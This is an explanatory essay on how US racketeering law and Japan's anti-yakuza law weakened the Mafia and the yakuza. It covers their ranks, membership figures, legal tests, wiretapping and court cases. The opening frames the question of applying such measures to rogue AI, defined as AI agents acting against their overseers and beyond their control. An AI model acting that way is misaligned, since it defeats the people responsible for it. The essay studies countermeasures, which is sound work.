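# How law shrank the American Mafia and Japan's yakuza, and whether the same could be done to rogue AI

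## The American Mafia and the yakuza: what they were and how far they have shrunk

The American Mafia, also known as La Cosa Nostra ("our thing"), is a group of Italian American crime organizations that took its lasting form by 1931 and later operated in about two dozen US cities. The yakuza are Japan's traditional crime syndicates, which Japanese law and police call boryokudan ("violence groups"). Both still exist but are far smaller than they once were. The US government began a sustained legal campaign against the Mafia around 1980, and Japan began one against the yakuza in 1992.

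Those campaigns took hold of particular features of the two organizations, such as fixed ranks, known members and steady local income. Whether anything similar could work against rogue AI depends partly on whether it would have comparable features. (Rogue AI here means one or more AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them and outside their control.)

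### The American Mafia at its height

The basic unit of the American Mafia was the family, a local organization whose members did not have to be relatives. At the height of their power, families operated in at least 24 American cities, with five in New York City, according to James B. Jacobs's research, which the University of Chicago summarized in *Beyond Goodfellas and The Godfather* (2020).

Every family had much the same ranks. Williams (1988) described them to a Senate subcommittee for the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, in *Effectiveness of the Government's Attack on La Cosa Nostra*. A boss ran the family, with an underboss as deputy. An adviser, the consigliere, mediated disputes and kept up important contacts but commanded nobody. Captains each led a crew of soldiers. Below the soldiers were associates, who worked with the family and shared in its profits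 without being members. Captains and everyone above them took a share of what soldiers and associates made from crime, according to Finckenauer's *La Cosa Nostra in the United States*, an overview for the National Institute of Justice from about 2000.

Only soldiers and the ranks above them were "made" members. A candidate had to be male and of Italian descent, serve an apprenticeship, find a boss to propose him, win the approval of the other families and go through a secret ceremony. He swore an oath of omertà, the code of silence, which forbade him to betray anyone in the family or tell police anything that might incriminate anyone in organized crime. The penalty for breaking it was death. A member who pleaded guilty in court without the family's permission also risked death.

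The Commission, a committee of leading bosses, stood above the families, but its power is easy to overstate. Williams described the Mafia as a confederation of largely independent local organizations that acknowledged the Commission's authority. Finckenauer wrote that the Commission consisted of the five New York bosses, who settled disputes between families and coordinated their control of unions, construction, trucking and garbage hauling. Jacobs found no national body that governed the families. These accounts are consistent if the Commission mostly settled disputes among families that otherwise ran their own affairs.

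The income came in two tiers. Soldiers and associates ran the street businesses of gambling, drug sales and loan-sharking (lending on harsh terms and collecting by threat). Williams thought these businesses needed little beyond intimidation. The leaders handled the unions, the industries and the bribery of politicians, all of which depended on personal contacts and delicate agreements with people outside the family.

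Once a family controlled a union's officers, it could take money from an employer in return for not calling a strike, or sell the employer a contract that shortchanged the workers. It could also drain the union's benefit funds. By 1988, Williams reported, the families had shifted from looting the unions themselves, which took in $9.5 billion a year nationwide, to stealing from union pension and welfare funds, which held more than $1 trillion. One method was to set up a dental clinic or a legal service that billed the fund and provided nothing.

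In New York's garbage trade, the families used their power over union locals to control the whole industry. They set up a cartel of hauling companies and threatened anyone outside it with labor trouble, disruption and violence. Customers had no cheaper hauler to turn to, so they paid a surcharge that became known as the "mob tax". The cartel lasted almost 50 years, and Finckenauer put its cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

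### The yakuza at their height

The yakuza have always been many separate syndicates, each a pyramid with a boss at the top. The three largest today are the Yamaguchi-gumi, the Sumiyoshi-kai and the Inagawa-kai. The tie between boss and follower was personal. A recruit became the *kobun*, roughly "child", of an *oyabun*, or "parent", who expected obedience and owed protection in return.

In *How Similar Are Modern Criminal Syndicates to Traditional Mafias?*, Reuter and Paoli (2020) count this sort of invented kinship among the features that the yakuza share with the American and Sicilian mafias, the 'Ndrangheta of Calabria and the Chinese triads. Members commit for life and in principle cannot refuse an order, which gives a boss far more freedom in using them than any employer has with employees. The bond also limits recruitment, because it holds only people who already accept the values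 behind it.

The yakuza differed most from the American Mafia in their openness. Belonging to a syndicate was, and still is, legal. Syndicates kept offices and members carried business cards. In Gendai ismedia's *30 years from the Bōtaihō (Anti-yakuza law)* (2023), a senior investigator explains that a bar with a drunken customer who refused to pay could telephone the local yakuza office. Members would come in through the back door so as not to disturb the other customers, take the man outside by the collar and punish him there. The investigator thought this was why bars and yakuza stayed connected.

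Bars and restaurants paid protection money for this service whether or not they wanted it. One veteran told Gendai ismedia that when a restaurant refused, his group sometimes drove a dump truck into it, and that the owners paid once they had reopened. During the boom of the late 1980s the bosses also moved into land and shares. Susumu Ishii, head of the Inagawa-kai, promoted the buying up of shares in the Tokyu Corporation. Nomura Securities, then Japan's largest brokerage, played a part, and the resulting scandal forced out its chairman. Reuter and Tonry (2020), in *Organized Crime*, note that the yakuza also provided important services to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party over many decades.

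### How many members, and who counts them

FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told a House subcommittee in February 1966 that the American Mafia had more than 5,000 members, over 2,000 of them in the New York area (testimony reprinted on the history website The American Mafia as *Federal budget hearings, 1966*). The following year, a presidential task force gave the same total, divided among 24 groups. By 1988 the FBI estimated that there were 25 families and at least 2,000 members. About twelve years later, Finckenauer put membership at 1,100, roughly four-fifths of it around New York, and described the families in Cleveland, Detroit, Kansas City, Los Angeles and New Orleans as weak or gone. The most recent official estimate appears to be on the FBI's *Transnational Organized Crime* web page, as archived in December 2020. It gives a combined figure of more than 3,000 "members and associates".

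Japan's National Police Agency publishes a yearly count of the yakuza. The count peaked at 184,100 in 1963, according to Tokyo Reporter (2020). It was still above 80,000 in 2009 but had fallen to 17,600 by the end of 2025, including 9,400 full members, as Nippon.com reports in *As Japan's Organized Crime Gangs Decline, Fast-Moving Tokuryū Groups Increase Presence*. The three largest syndicates account for about 12,100 of the 17,600.

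| Organization and year | Full members | Associates | Both together | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American Mafia, 1966 | more than 5,000 | not given | not given | The American Mafia (website) |
| American Mafia, 1988 | at least 2,000 | not given | not given | Williams |
| American Mafia, about 2000 | 1,100 | about 10,000 | about 11,100 | Finckenauer |
| American Mafia, 2020 | not given | not given | more than 3,000 | FBI |
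| Yakuza, 1963 | not given | not given | 184,100 | Tokyo Reporter |
| Yakuza, 2019 | 14,400 | 13,800 | 28,200 | Tokyo Reporter |
| Yakuza, 2025 | 9,400 | 8,200 | 17,600 | Nippon.com |

The American numbers are much less certain than the Japanese ones. An initiation ceremony separates members from everyone else, but it is secret, so the FBI has to identify members through informants, undercover agents and intercepted conversations. Williams warned the senators that the organization's size was difficult to determine. The Federation of American Scientists, in a 1998 page titled *La Cosa Nostra*, gave 2,000 made members in 24 families, nearly twice what Finckenauer reported about two years later. A real drop of 900 members in that time seems unlikely, since the FBI's own goal was a cut of 25 percent, so the higher figure was probably already out of date.

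Japanese police could build a file on each person. A senior officer told Gendai ismedia that, to prepare for the 1992 Anti-Boryokudan Act, police had yakuza sign statements giving their name, address, date of birth, when they had joined, their rank, their boss and the younger members under them. Police then attached a business card and a photograph. These files make the count firmer, but it covers only people whom police have documented. It leaves out anyone who formally quits but keeps working with old colleagues. The National Police Agency has found both former and current yakuza at the core of the tokuryu, which are anonymous, short-lived crime groups that recruit largely online.

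Comparing a total that includes associates with a count of full members alone produces a false trend. Gendai ismedia gives 56,600 yakuza in 1992 and 11,400 in 2022. These appear to be full members only, since they are consistent with the 14,400 full members counted in 2019 and not with that year's total of 28,200. Comparing the 1963 total with the 2022 figure would show a fall of 94 percent. The total fell 90 percent from 1963 to 2025, and the number of full members fell 83 percent from 1992 to 2025.

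Scholars can get this wrong too. Reuter and Paoli put the yakuza's peak above 180,000 and describe these as ritually affiliated members, which is probably a misreading. The peak figure of 184,100 seems to belong to the same series as the 87,000 that police counted in 2004, when full membership was only about 44,000.

The American figures can mislead in the same way. The FBI's 3,000 looks like growth from Finckenauer's 1,100, but like a collapse if his 10,000 associates are added to the earlier figure. I would not rely on either comparison, because associates are not sworn in, and two estimators can differ widely on who counts as one.

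Membership also leaves out income, violence and control of industries, and experts disagree about how weak the New York families have become. In October 2025 federal prosecutors charged members and associates of four of the five families over rigged poker games that allegedly took about $7 million from players. Federico Varese, a sociologist who studies mafias, told TIME that the five families now have a few hundred members in all and are "very weak", though he added that the case made them look stronger than people had thought. Bruce Mouw, the retired FBI supervisor known for the 1992 conviction of the Gambino boss John Gotti, told Newsday that they have as many members as in Gotti's heyday, but gave no number. The FBI has meanwhile merged its five New York squads, one for each family, into a single unit, so fewer specialists can now settle the question.

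Even if Mouw is right, the families have lost a great deal. Louis Ferrante, a former Gambino member, told TIME that they no longer have the big construction and garbage rackets and have gone back to gambling. *After decades in the shadows, New York Mafia takes center-stage again* (Geller and Neumeister, 2025) quotes the mob writer Jerry Capeci as saying that they "stopped killing people". But fewer killings are weak evidence of lost power, because a group that is feared enough rarely has to use force.

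A group with few members can still be powerful. When Finckenauer counted only 1,100 members in the American Mafia, he still judged it better able than any other crime group in the country to monopolize markets and corrupt officials. Income would be the most useful measure, but it is the least reliable. Reuter and Tonry reviewed estimates of organized crime's revenues and social costs and found that none had a sound conceptual basis or strong evidence behind it. Revenues are hard to estimate because the finances are hidden, and social costs are hard to estimate because nobody knows what a place like Sicily would look like without its mafia.

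### Why earlier efforts failed

Federal neglect gave the American families decades to grow. Jacobs found that Hoover's FBI largely ignored organized crime before the 1970s, although families had begun infiltrating unions as early as the 1910s. In 1951 a congressional committee under Senator Estes Kefauver publicly warned that a nationwide crime cartel operated in many large cities. Six years later authorities discovered at least 75 organized crime leaders at a meeting in Apalachin, New York, and further Senate hearings followed.

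Federal neglect of the Mafia lessened after the 1950s. Attorney General Robert Kennedy launched a concerted effort against it early in the 1960s. In 1963 Joseph Valachi, a soldier who had turned informant, publicly described the organization's history and rituals to a Senate subcommittee. Congress then gave investigators more tools, including court-authorized electronic surveillance in organized crime cases from 1968. The FBI later wrote that its campaign "turned a corner" as a result.

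Prosecutors still charged single crimes, and the men who gave the orders sat several ranks above the people who carried them out. Williams told the senators that when prosecutors did catch a leader, the penalty was for what seemed an unimportant crime, because no single trial could present the whole picture. A family could also replace a member who was convicted. Prosecutors had no good way around these problems until Congress passed the racketeering law known as RICO in 1970, and even then they were slow to use it.

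Japanese police met a similar limit, although they knew far better whom they were dealing with. In the 1960s they arrested yakuza in large numbers, but the syndicates survived. An arrest dealt with one person's crime but did not make the syndicate unlawful or stop bars from paying it, so members could return to it after prison. At the start of the 1980s police still counted a little over 60,000 full members, and by 1990, with the economy booming, there were 68,700.

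## Writing a law that reaches the organization

When a family boss wanted a debtor frightened, he told a captain, who told a soldier, who went to see the debtor. Police could arrest the soldier, but nobody outside the family had seen the boss do anything. Coffey (1990), in *Selection, Analysis, and Approval of Federal RICO Prosecutions*, likened the contest to a siege in which the bosses tried to confine prosecutions to "the hapless soldiers manning the walls of the fort". Coffey, then deputy chief of the Justice Department's organized crime section, wrote that investigators usually knew who ran a family and how it operated, even when they could not convict its boss.

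Legislators have tried three kinds of law to close that gap. The United States made it a crime to run an organization through crime. Japan put its syndicates on an official list and restricted what their members could do. Italy made membership itself a crime.

### How RICO came about

The US Congress considered the Italian approach first. In 1966 Senator John McClellan, who had led hearings on the Mafia, introduced a bill to make membership a felony with a minimum sentence of five years. *Criminalizing Yakuza Membership* (Reilly, 2014) quotes the bill's definition of the Mafia as a secret society operating under a "code of terror and reprisal". Congress did not pass the bill. A ban on membership alone would have been hard to defend in court, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Scales v. United States* (1961) that the government could punish membership only when a person was active in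 an organization, knew its illegal aims and intended to further them.

G. Robert Blakey, a lawyer who worked with McClellan, drafted a different sort of law, and Congress passed it in October 1970 as part of the Organized Crime Control Act. In its findings, Congress blamed the growth of organized crime on weak rules for gathering evidence and penalties that were too limited.

The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, or RICO, attaches heavier consequences to a list of existing crimes when people commit them in a certain way. It does not mention the Mafia, and it forbids nothing that was previously legal, as the Congressional Research Service's *RICO* (2016), a guide written for Congress, points out.

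### What a prosecutor has to prove

Most RICO cases rely on one subsection of the statute, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2020). It covers a person who works for or associates with an enterprise and conducts or takes part in conducting its affairs through a pattern of racketeering activity, and each of those terms has a legal meaning.

A person is any individual or body that can hold an interest in property, so a company can be a defendant. An enterprise can be a company, a union or any other legal entity, or a group of people "associated in fact" with no legal existence. The person and the enterprise must be different. In a Mafia case, the boss is the defendant and the family is the enterprise whose affairs he conducted.

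It was unclear at first whether RICO covered crime families. Some defendants argued that Congress meant only to protect legitimate businesses and unions from infiltration. A federal appeals court agreed in the case of Novia Turkette, whom prosecutors accused of leading a group that dealt drugs, committed arson and bribed police. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *United States v. Turkette* (1981) and held that a wholly criminal group can be an enterprise. Otherwise, prosecutors could have used RICO against a crime family only if they found a legitimate business or union that it had corrupted.

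In *Boyle v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the only structure such a group needs is a shared purpose, relationships among its members and enough time together to pursue that purpose. It doesn't need ranks, rules, regular meetings or a name. The defendant belonged to a loose crew of bank thieves that seems to have had no leader.

In *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1993), a case about outside accountants, the Supreme Court ruled that "conducting" the enterprise's affairs means taking some part in running it. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling as covering top managers and subordinates with broad discretion in carrying out orders. Reilly thinks it lets prosecutors target every level of a criminal organization. The two readings could lead to different outcomes for a junior associate, but not for a boss.

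The pattern is made up of crimes on RICO's list, known as predicate offences, which include murder, extortion, bribery, gambling, drug dealing, loan-sharking, fraud and theft from union benefit funds. A pattern needs at least two of these crimes, and the last must come within ten years of an earlier one. Time in prison does not count toward the ten years, so a leader who serves a long sentence between crimes does not break the pattern.

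In *H.J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell* (1989), in which telephone customers accused a company of bribing the officials who set its rates, the Supreme Court explained that two crimes form a pattern only if they are related and show continuity. Crimes can be related, for example, by having similar purposes, participants, victims or methods. Continuity can be either a series of crimes over a substantial period or a threat that the crimes will go on. The Congressional Research Service notes that lower courts have been reluctant to accept a series lasting less than a year. Courts generally presume a threat of further crimes when the enterprise's business is itself illegal, so continuity is much easier to prove against a crime family than against an ordinary company.

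Prosecutors can use a predicate offence in a RICO case whether or not anyone has already been convicted of it. A single trial can therefore cover many years of a family's activity, which Williams had found impossible under the older laws.

Of RICO's three other subsections, the first bars investing racketeering income in an enterprise, and the second bars gaining or keeping control of an enterprise through racketeering. The third makes it a crime to conspire to do any of these things. In *Salinas v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a person can be guilty of this conspiracy by agreeing to further a plan that, if carried out, would include two predicate offences, even without personally committing them or agreeing to commit them.

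Each violation carries up to 20 years in prison, or up to life if one of the predicate offences carries a life sentence. The defendant must also forfeit the proceeds, any interest in the enterprise, and any property or contract that gave him influence over it. Title to the property passes to the government when the crime occurs, so a boss cannot easily protect it by signing it over to a relative. A judge can freeze it before trial.

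RICO also has a civil part. A court can order someone to give up a stake in an enterprise, forbid that person to work in a given field, or reorganize or dissolve the enterprise. The government used these powers to ask for trusteeships, meaning outside supervision, over unions that the Mafia had controlled. Private citizens and companies can also sue and collect three times their losses.

### An invented case

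Suppose a family lends a restaurant owner $10,000 at 5 percent interest a week. He stops paying. The boss tells a captain to frighten him, and a soldier threatens to break his hands. Seven months later the boss has an associate pay a city inspector $5,000 to approve unsafe work by a construction company that gives the family a share of its profits.

Under the older approach, one prosecutor might charge the soldier with extortion and another the associate with bribery. Each jury would hear about a single crime by a minor figure. The boss would not be charged in either case unless someone testified against him, and even then he would face the penalty for only one threat or one bribe.

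A RICO prosecutor can put both events in one case against the boss. The family is the enterprise, and he runs it. Threatening a borrower to collect a loan is a federal crime on RICO's list. Bribery is on the list too, if state law allows a sentence of more than a year. Someone who orders a crime is as guilty of it as the person who carries it out, so the threat and the bribe both count as the boss's own predicate offences. They are related because members and associates of the family committed them to make money for it. They show continuity because threats and bribes are how the family regularly does business. The enterprise must also affect interstate commerce, but a small effect is enough, and the construction company's purchases from other states would probably qualify.

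The boss now faces up to 20 years for racketeering and up to 20 more for conspiracy. He would also lose what he earned from the loan and the construction company. If he had ordered the debtor's murder as well, he could face life in prison.

For the loan, prosecutors don't need to prove a pattern. RICO treats collecting an unlawful debt as a violation in itself if the lender is in the business of charging at least twice the legal rate. Five percent a week is 260 percent a year, far above that threshold.

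If the boss had instead bribed the inspector to approve an extension to his own house, with no benefit to the family, the bribe would probably not be related to the threat, so the two might not form a pattern.

RICO does not make it easier to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the boss gave the two orders, which is the hardest part of the case because only people inside the family heard them. But proving two orders could now send a boss to prison for decades, and prosecutors could present the evidence of them alongside everything else they knew about the family.

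### Japan's Anti-Boryokudan Act

Japanese police had trouble charging even the yakuza members who demanded money, let alone their bosses. Yoshida (1993), in *暴力団員による不当な行為の防止等に関する法律の立法過程*, an account by the police official who worked on the bill, explains that by the late 1980s the three largest syndicates included about half of all yakuza. Their names had become so frightening that a member could often get money just by mentioning his syndicate. In many cases this was not a crime, because he had made no threat and used no violence.

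In June 1990 gangsters shot dead a bystander they had mistaken for a rival. The next month the National Police Agency set up a team to prepare a law, and it sent four scholars to study how the United States, Germany, France and Italy took away criminal profits. Yoshida says that the law owed little to foreign models. By November the agency had decided to restrict yakuza but not the general public, and to name the syndicates officially so that everyone knew whom the rules covered. It accepted that some small gangs would escape the rules, and chose to pass whatever was ready and improve the law later.

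The Diet, Japan's parliament, unanimously passed the Anti-Boryokudan Act in 1991, and it took effect on March 1, 1992. Its Japanese title, *暴力団員による不当な行為の防止等に関する法律*, translates roughly as "Act on the Prevention of Unjust Acts by Boryokudan Members". Most of its restrictions apply only to members of designated syndicates, and a syndicate must meet three tests to be designated.

Under the first test, the group's real purpose, whatever it claims, must be to let members use its power to intimidate to earn a living, build wealth or run a business. Under the third, the group must have ranks controlled by a leader.

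The second test is whether the share of people with criminal records exceeds a threshold, either among the group's senior members or among all its members. The government sets the threshold for each group size so that a random group of that many Japanese people would have at most a one in 100,000 chance of reaching it. Only certain crimes count, generally for ten years after a prison sentence ends or five years after a fine.

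The size of the group matters because small groups vary more by chance. Suppose that 1 percent of the public had a qualifying record. If *p* is that share and *n* the size of the group, the chance of finding at least *k* people with records is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

This probability first drops below one in 100,000 at four people in a group of ten (40 percent) and at eight people in a group of 100 (8 percent). The 1 percent figure is hypothetical. The test gives officials a number they can defend in court, which is useful because the first test depends much more on judgment.

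A prefecture's public safety commission, the civilian board that oversees its police, makes the designation. It must first hold a hearing where the syndicate can argue and submit evidence. The National Public Safety Commission must then confirm that the syndicate meets the tests, relying on outside experts to assess its purpose. A designation lasts three years, after which the prefecture's commission must repeat the process.

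Members of a designated syndicate may not use its power to make any of the 27 kinds of demand the act now lists, including demands for protection money, hush money, forced "donations", a share of a building contract or the cancellation of a debt. A member breaks this rule if he makes a listed demand while displaying the syndicate's power, and nobody has to prove that he threatened anyone in the ordinary criminal sense.

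The commission can order him to stop and, if he seems likely to try again, can issue an order against repetition that lasts up to a year. Only disobeying an order is a crime. In 2009, when 22 syndicates were designated, commissions issued 2,119 orders to stop and 65 orders against repetition, according to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Offenders Associated with Boryokudan (Organized Crime Groups)*. Reilly reports that police made only four arrests for violations of the act in 2010.

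Those figures could mean that the orders worked or that they were easy to live with. A senior yakuza gave some support for both readings when he told Gendai ismedia that at first his side was fine as long as it obeyed the orders, which were "much better than being arrested for extortion". For him the law had replaced a possible prison sentence with a warning. But another veteran recalled that once the law was in force, some shops openly refused to pay and members who depended on protection money quit.

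### How Japan extended its law upward

The first version of the act contained little that could be used against bosses. Members of the agency's advisory panel had foreseen this problem. Yoshida records a suggestion from December 1990 that the law should find some way to hold superiors responsible for their subordinates' actions, because conspiracy was so hard to prove.

The Diet moved in that direction by amending the law. In 1993 it barred senior members from ordering others to recruit by intimidation. In 1997 it let commissions send orders to a syndicate's leaders when a member made illegal demands as part of the syndicate's business. The same amendment covered some nonmembers who used a syndicate's name to make demands.

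The change that hurt bosses most was probably their new liability for damages. In 2004 the Diet made the heads of syndicates liable for damage that their members caused in gang wars, and in 2008 it extended this to damage caused by members who used the syndicate's power to raise funds. (Reilly dates both the recruiting rules and the wider liability to 2007, but the notes in the act show that the recruiting rules go back to 1993.) Reilly describes a lawsuit by the owner of a Thai bar that a gang affiliated with the Yamaguchi-gumi had wrecked. A court ordered the syndicate's head, Shinobu Tsukasa, to pay 15 million yen, although he was in prison at the time. The owner did not have to show that Tsukasa had ordered the attack or even known of it. An American prosecutor would have had to show something of the kind to convict him, though the lawsuit cost Tsukasa only money.

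In 2012 the Diet added two special designations. One is for syndicates at war with each other. It lasts three months at a time and bars members from gathering in large numbers or opening new offices in zones that the commission marks out. The other is for especially dangerous syndicates. Police can arrest their members for making illegal demands in such a zone without waiting for anyone to disobey an order. This power covers only syndicates with the second designation, although press reports at the time described it as instant arrest for yakuza.

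### Why most yakuza can still belong legally

Japan's drafters decided against outlawing membership in a syndicate largely because the constitution protects freedom of association. One opinion from the advisory panel was that the law should not ban membership alone. The panel thought that labelling a group was probably permissible, as long as the label was a basis for restricting conduct.

Police also had a practical reason to leave membership legal. Because yakuza operated openly, they were easy to count and watch, and Reilly notes that many observers feared a harsher law would drive them underground. Even the mild law did this to some extent. Reilly mentions a manual called *How to Evade the New Law*, which reportedly circulated among the syndicates. The Yamaguchi-gumi told local bosses to register their gangs as companies. Okayama Prefecture's public guide to driving out yakuza, *暴力団の追放に向けて*,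 describes groups taking down their signs and crests, giving up their business cards and posing as companies or political movements.

Italy accepted the risks that Japan avoided. Article 416-bis of its penal code, adopted in 1982, makes it a crime to belong to a mafia-type association. A group meets the definition if its members use the intimidating power of their bond, and the submission and silence it produces, to commit crimes or gain control of businesses. This is close to the first test Japan uses to put groups on its list of designated organizations, but in Italy members face prison. Other places also punish membership. Taiwan's *Organized Crime Prevention Act* (Ministry of Justice, 2023) sets prison terms of three to ten years for leading a criminal organization and six months to five years for taking part in one, with lighter treatment for minor participants.

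A membership offence is attractive when police know that a man leads a mafia but cannot tie him to any particular murder or bribe. It can also punish someone who has done nothing but join. In the United States it would have added less than it seems, because the Mafia's oath was secret, and proving that a man was a "made" member usually required the same informants and recordings that could prove his crimes.

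RICO suited a secret organization because prosecutors did not need a membership list and could charge associates who had never taken an oath. But they had to prove the enterprise and the pattern again in every trial, to the criminal standard, which took years of investigation. Designation suited an organization with an address and a letterhead. Japan proves the nature of a syndicate once every three years, and afterward officials need to show only that someone is a member and made an illegal demand. But officials usually learn of the demand only if the victim reports it, and the victim may have to go on living near the syndicate. A group without a hierarchy cannot be designated, though under *Boyle* it can still be a RICO enterprise.

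Japan's 1999 law on organized crime now includes an offence of planning a serious crime as part of an organized criminal group, if someone also takes a step to prepare it, according to the English version on the government's Japanese Law Translation site. Reilly argued in 2014 that the yakuza would remain influential until prosecutors could attach criminal liability to membership itself. Japan has never made membership a crime, yet the number of full members has kept falling, so the prediction looks too pessimistic, at least about membership numbers.

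### A decade of little use

Prosecutors were slow to use RICO. Williams told the Senate that they did not indict senior Mafia figures under the act in significant numbers until the 1980s. The government filed its first civil RICO suit in 1982, twelve years after the law passed. Williams attributed the delay partly to unfamiliarity with the statute and partly to doubt about how the courts would treat such a far-reaching law, but found it "difficult to justify" in hindsight.

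The doubt about the courts was reasonable, since until *Turkette* a judge could rule that a family was not an enterprise after a prosecutor had spent years on the case. But habit also seems to have mattered. *Outgunning the Mob* (Wallance, 1994) describes how Blakey ran seminars to teach FBI agents and prosecutors to use the law he had written, and met resistance or indifference. They were used to investigating one person's crimes, and RICO required them to start with an organization and work out who did what in it.

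Jim Kossler, an FBI agent in New York, eventually took up the idea and reorganized the bureau's work there to gather the kind of evidence RICO required. Major convictions followed, including those in the Commission trial of leading New York bosses. The law's text had hardly changed in the meantime, so its wording alone cannot explain the timing. The convictions also depended on a Supreme Court ruling, a new way of organizing investigators and someone willing to keep explaining the statute for ten years.

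### Does RICO punish people for the company they keep?

The best-known criticism of RICO comes from Gerard Lynch, a law professor who later became a federal judge. In 1987 he called it "the crime of being a criminal". Prosecutors traditionally have to prove that a defendant committed a particular act at a particular time. Lynch argued that RICO moves the focus to a person's whole criminal career and associations. A jury may hear about many crimes by many people, and a minor defendant may look guilty because of the others on trial.

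The standard reply is that association alone is never enough. Prosecutors must prove the predicate offences, or an agreement to further them, beyond reasonable doubt, and all of those offences were already crimes. This answers the objection well for a boss charged with ordering several murders, but less well for a soldier charged with conspiracy, who need not have committed two predicate offences himself. Evidence that he swore loyalty to a criminal family will make it much easier for a jury to believe that he agreed to its crimes, though he can still be acquitted.

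Large trials make this worse. Coffey cites one in which 21 defendants stood trial together for more than 17 months, with more than 275 witnesses. An appeals court found that the trial had not violated their right to due process. In another case, a judge accepted that the defendants could in principle be tried together but split the trial because it had become unmanageable. Defendants therefore have some protection, but it depends heavily on the judge.

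A second objection is that the law is too vague. In *H.J. Inc.*, Justice Antonin Scalia and three colleagues complained that the Court had given only "meager guidance" on the meaning of a pattern, and hinted that someone might successfully challenge RICO on that ground. Coffey replied that the predicate offences are not vague, that people commit them knowingly, and that every appeals court to consider the question had upheld the law. The First Circuit did so again in 1990, in a case against the Angiulo family of Boston. This reply is convincing for Mafia defendants, since nobody running a loan-sharking business needs a precise definition of "pattern" to know that it is illegal. It is much less clear when a dispute becomes racketeering if the defendant is an ordinary company accused of several related frauds.

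The Justice Department's own safeguard is to require local federal prosecutors to get approval from its organized crime section before bringing a RICO case. Coffey, who helped run the section and was hardly a neutral judge of it, wrote that it authorized 111 indictments in 1989, about the usual number. The figure does suggest that the department was using the law sparingly. But a later administration could loosen this policy, and it doesn't apply to private lawsuits, in which companies can accuse each other of racketeering and seek triple damages.

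Japan had a similar dispute over fairness. At the Yamaguchi-gumi's designation hearing in 1992, its representative, Masaru Takumi, argued that the act discriminated against yakuza because of their social status, in breach of the constitution's guarantee of equality. The syndicate sued but later withdrew the suit. Another syndicate, the Aizu-Kotetsu, continued its challenge, and the Kyoto District Court ruled against it in 1995. The court accepted that the law would restrict members' lives but held that treating them differently was reasonable, given the conduct the law was meant to prevent.

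Police use of other laws gives Takumi's complaint more weight. In the same period the National Police Agency told forces across the country to arrest yakuza whatever the charge. A senior investigator told Gendai ismedia that police used the Rabies Prevention Law against bosses who had not vaccinated their dogs, and the Fisheries Law against members who had done a little poaching. Membership remained legal, but police could arrest members for things they would probably have ignored in anyone else.

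## Gathering proof and convicting the leaders

Even with RICO, prosecutors had to prove that a boss had given the orders, and the people who heard those orders had sworn never to repeat them. From about 1980, American investigators got around the oath mainly by recording what the bosses said. Japanese prosecutors rarely had such recordings. In their most important case, against the head of the Kudo-kai syndicate, they asked judges to infer from the way the syndicate worked that he had given the orders.

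### One squad for each family

Jim Kossler, the FBI agent who had taken up Blakey's ideas about RICO, assigned a team of agents to each of New York's five families. According to *Busting the Mob* (Jacobs, Panarella and Worthington, 1994), a history of the federal campaign with documents from its main trials, each team charted its family's organization, identified the members and their ranks, and worked out which rackets and industries the family was in. Kossler expected this work to lead to prosecutions. By the mid-1980s the New York office had 165 agents working on organized crime.

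The new approach made small cases more useful. An arrest that would once have ended with one bookmaker paying a fine could now help show which captain the bookmaker answered to and where the money went.

The FBI also had to stop competing with other agencies. Federal, state and city investigators had long distrusted one another, each suspecting the others of leaking information or taking credit unfairly. Kossler reached an agreement with the New York Police Department to share resources and intelligence. The FBI had the larger budget and, from 1980, a computer network that held what its offices nationwide knew about organized crime. City detectives had informants and knew the streets, so they could confirm or correct the FBI's theories about who held which rank. According to Williams, investigators from New York State's Organized Crime Task Force and the Labor Department also joined. Prosecutors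 could follow a case from state to federal court or back, because one office could temporarily appoint a prosecutor from another.

FBI agent Joseph Pistone spent 1976 to 1982 among members of the Bonanno family under a false name. He began by going to the bars and restaurants they used, then gave them a share in fake crimes and introduced other agents as his partners. Shortly before the FBI ended the operation, the family promised to make him a member. When the other families learned who he was, they removed the Bonannos from the Commission. As a result, the Bonanno boss was the only one of New York's five bosses to live through the Commission case a few years later without standing trial in it.

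### Listening to the bosses

Under the 1968 wiretap law, investigators who want to record people must show a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and that other methods would not be enough. An order lasts 30 days, though a judge can extend it, and agents must stop listening if a conversation is unrelated to the case. From 1986, an order could cover a person who kept changing phones or meeting places.

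Investigators therefore needed some evidence before they could record anybody, and it was hard to get against a boss who carefully stayed away from crimes. The state task force solved this in stages on Long Island, where the Lucchese family controlled much of the garbage trade. Robert Kubecka, who owned a small hauling company there, had refused for years to cooperate with the family and had suffered constant harassment. In 1982 he agreed to wear a recorder when he met its representatives. He never got close to Salvatore Avellino, who ran the family's garbage business, but a judge approved a tap on Avellino's home phone based on Kubecka's recordings.

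The phone calls were disappointing, but they revealed that Avellino spent his days driving the family's boss, Anthony Corallo, around in a Jaguar. In 1983, while Avellino and his wife were at a dinner dance, agents hid a microphone in the car's dashboard. They listened as Corallo, Avellino and their passengers discussed the family's business, including how the Commission worked and how the families dealt with each other. The task force gave the recordings to federal prosecutors. In 1989, gunmen sent by the Lucchese family killed Kubecka for his part in the investigation, along with his brother-in-law.

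Each step in this investigation justified a more intrusive one. The investigation also depended on someone outside the family taking the first risk and on a boss feeling safe talking in a car.

Jacobs and colleagues write that by the end of the 1980s, members could not talk anywhere without worrying that the government was listening. Agents had put microphones in homes, cars, restaurants and social clubs, and could sometimes pick up conversations in the street. Williams told the Senate that the fear of microphones kept members from communicating freely and running their businesses day to day. So surveillance probably hurt the families even when it recorded nothing useful, although nobody has measured by how much.

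This also weakened civil liberties. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the law developed so that once police had identified someone as the head of a Mafia family, they usually had enough evidence to bug his home and car. A judge still had to approve each order, but that protection is weaker when the main argument for the order is the target's position. Civil liberties groups seldom fought the issue in Mafia cases, where the facts were bad for them. They objected mainly that the government would later use the same methods against unpopular political groups.

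### The Concrete Club

The most important recordings at the Commission trial were about the concrete industry. Ralph Scopo was a soldier in the Colombo family and, from 1977 to 1985, president of the district council that represented New York's cement and concrete workers. In 1983 the FBI recorded him demanding money from contractors in several conversations.

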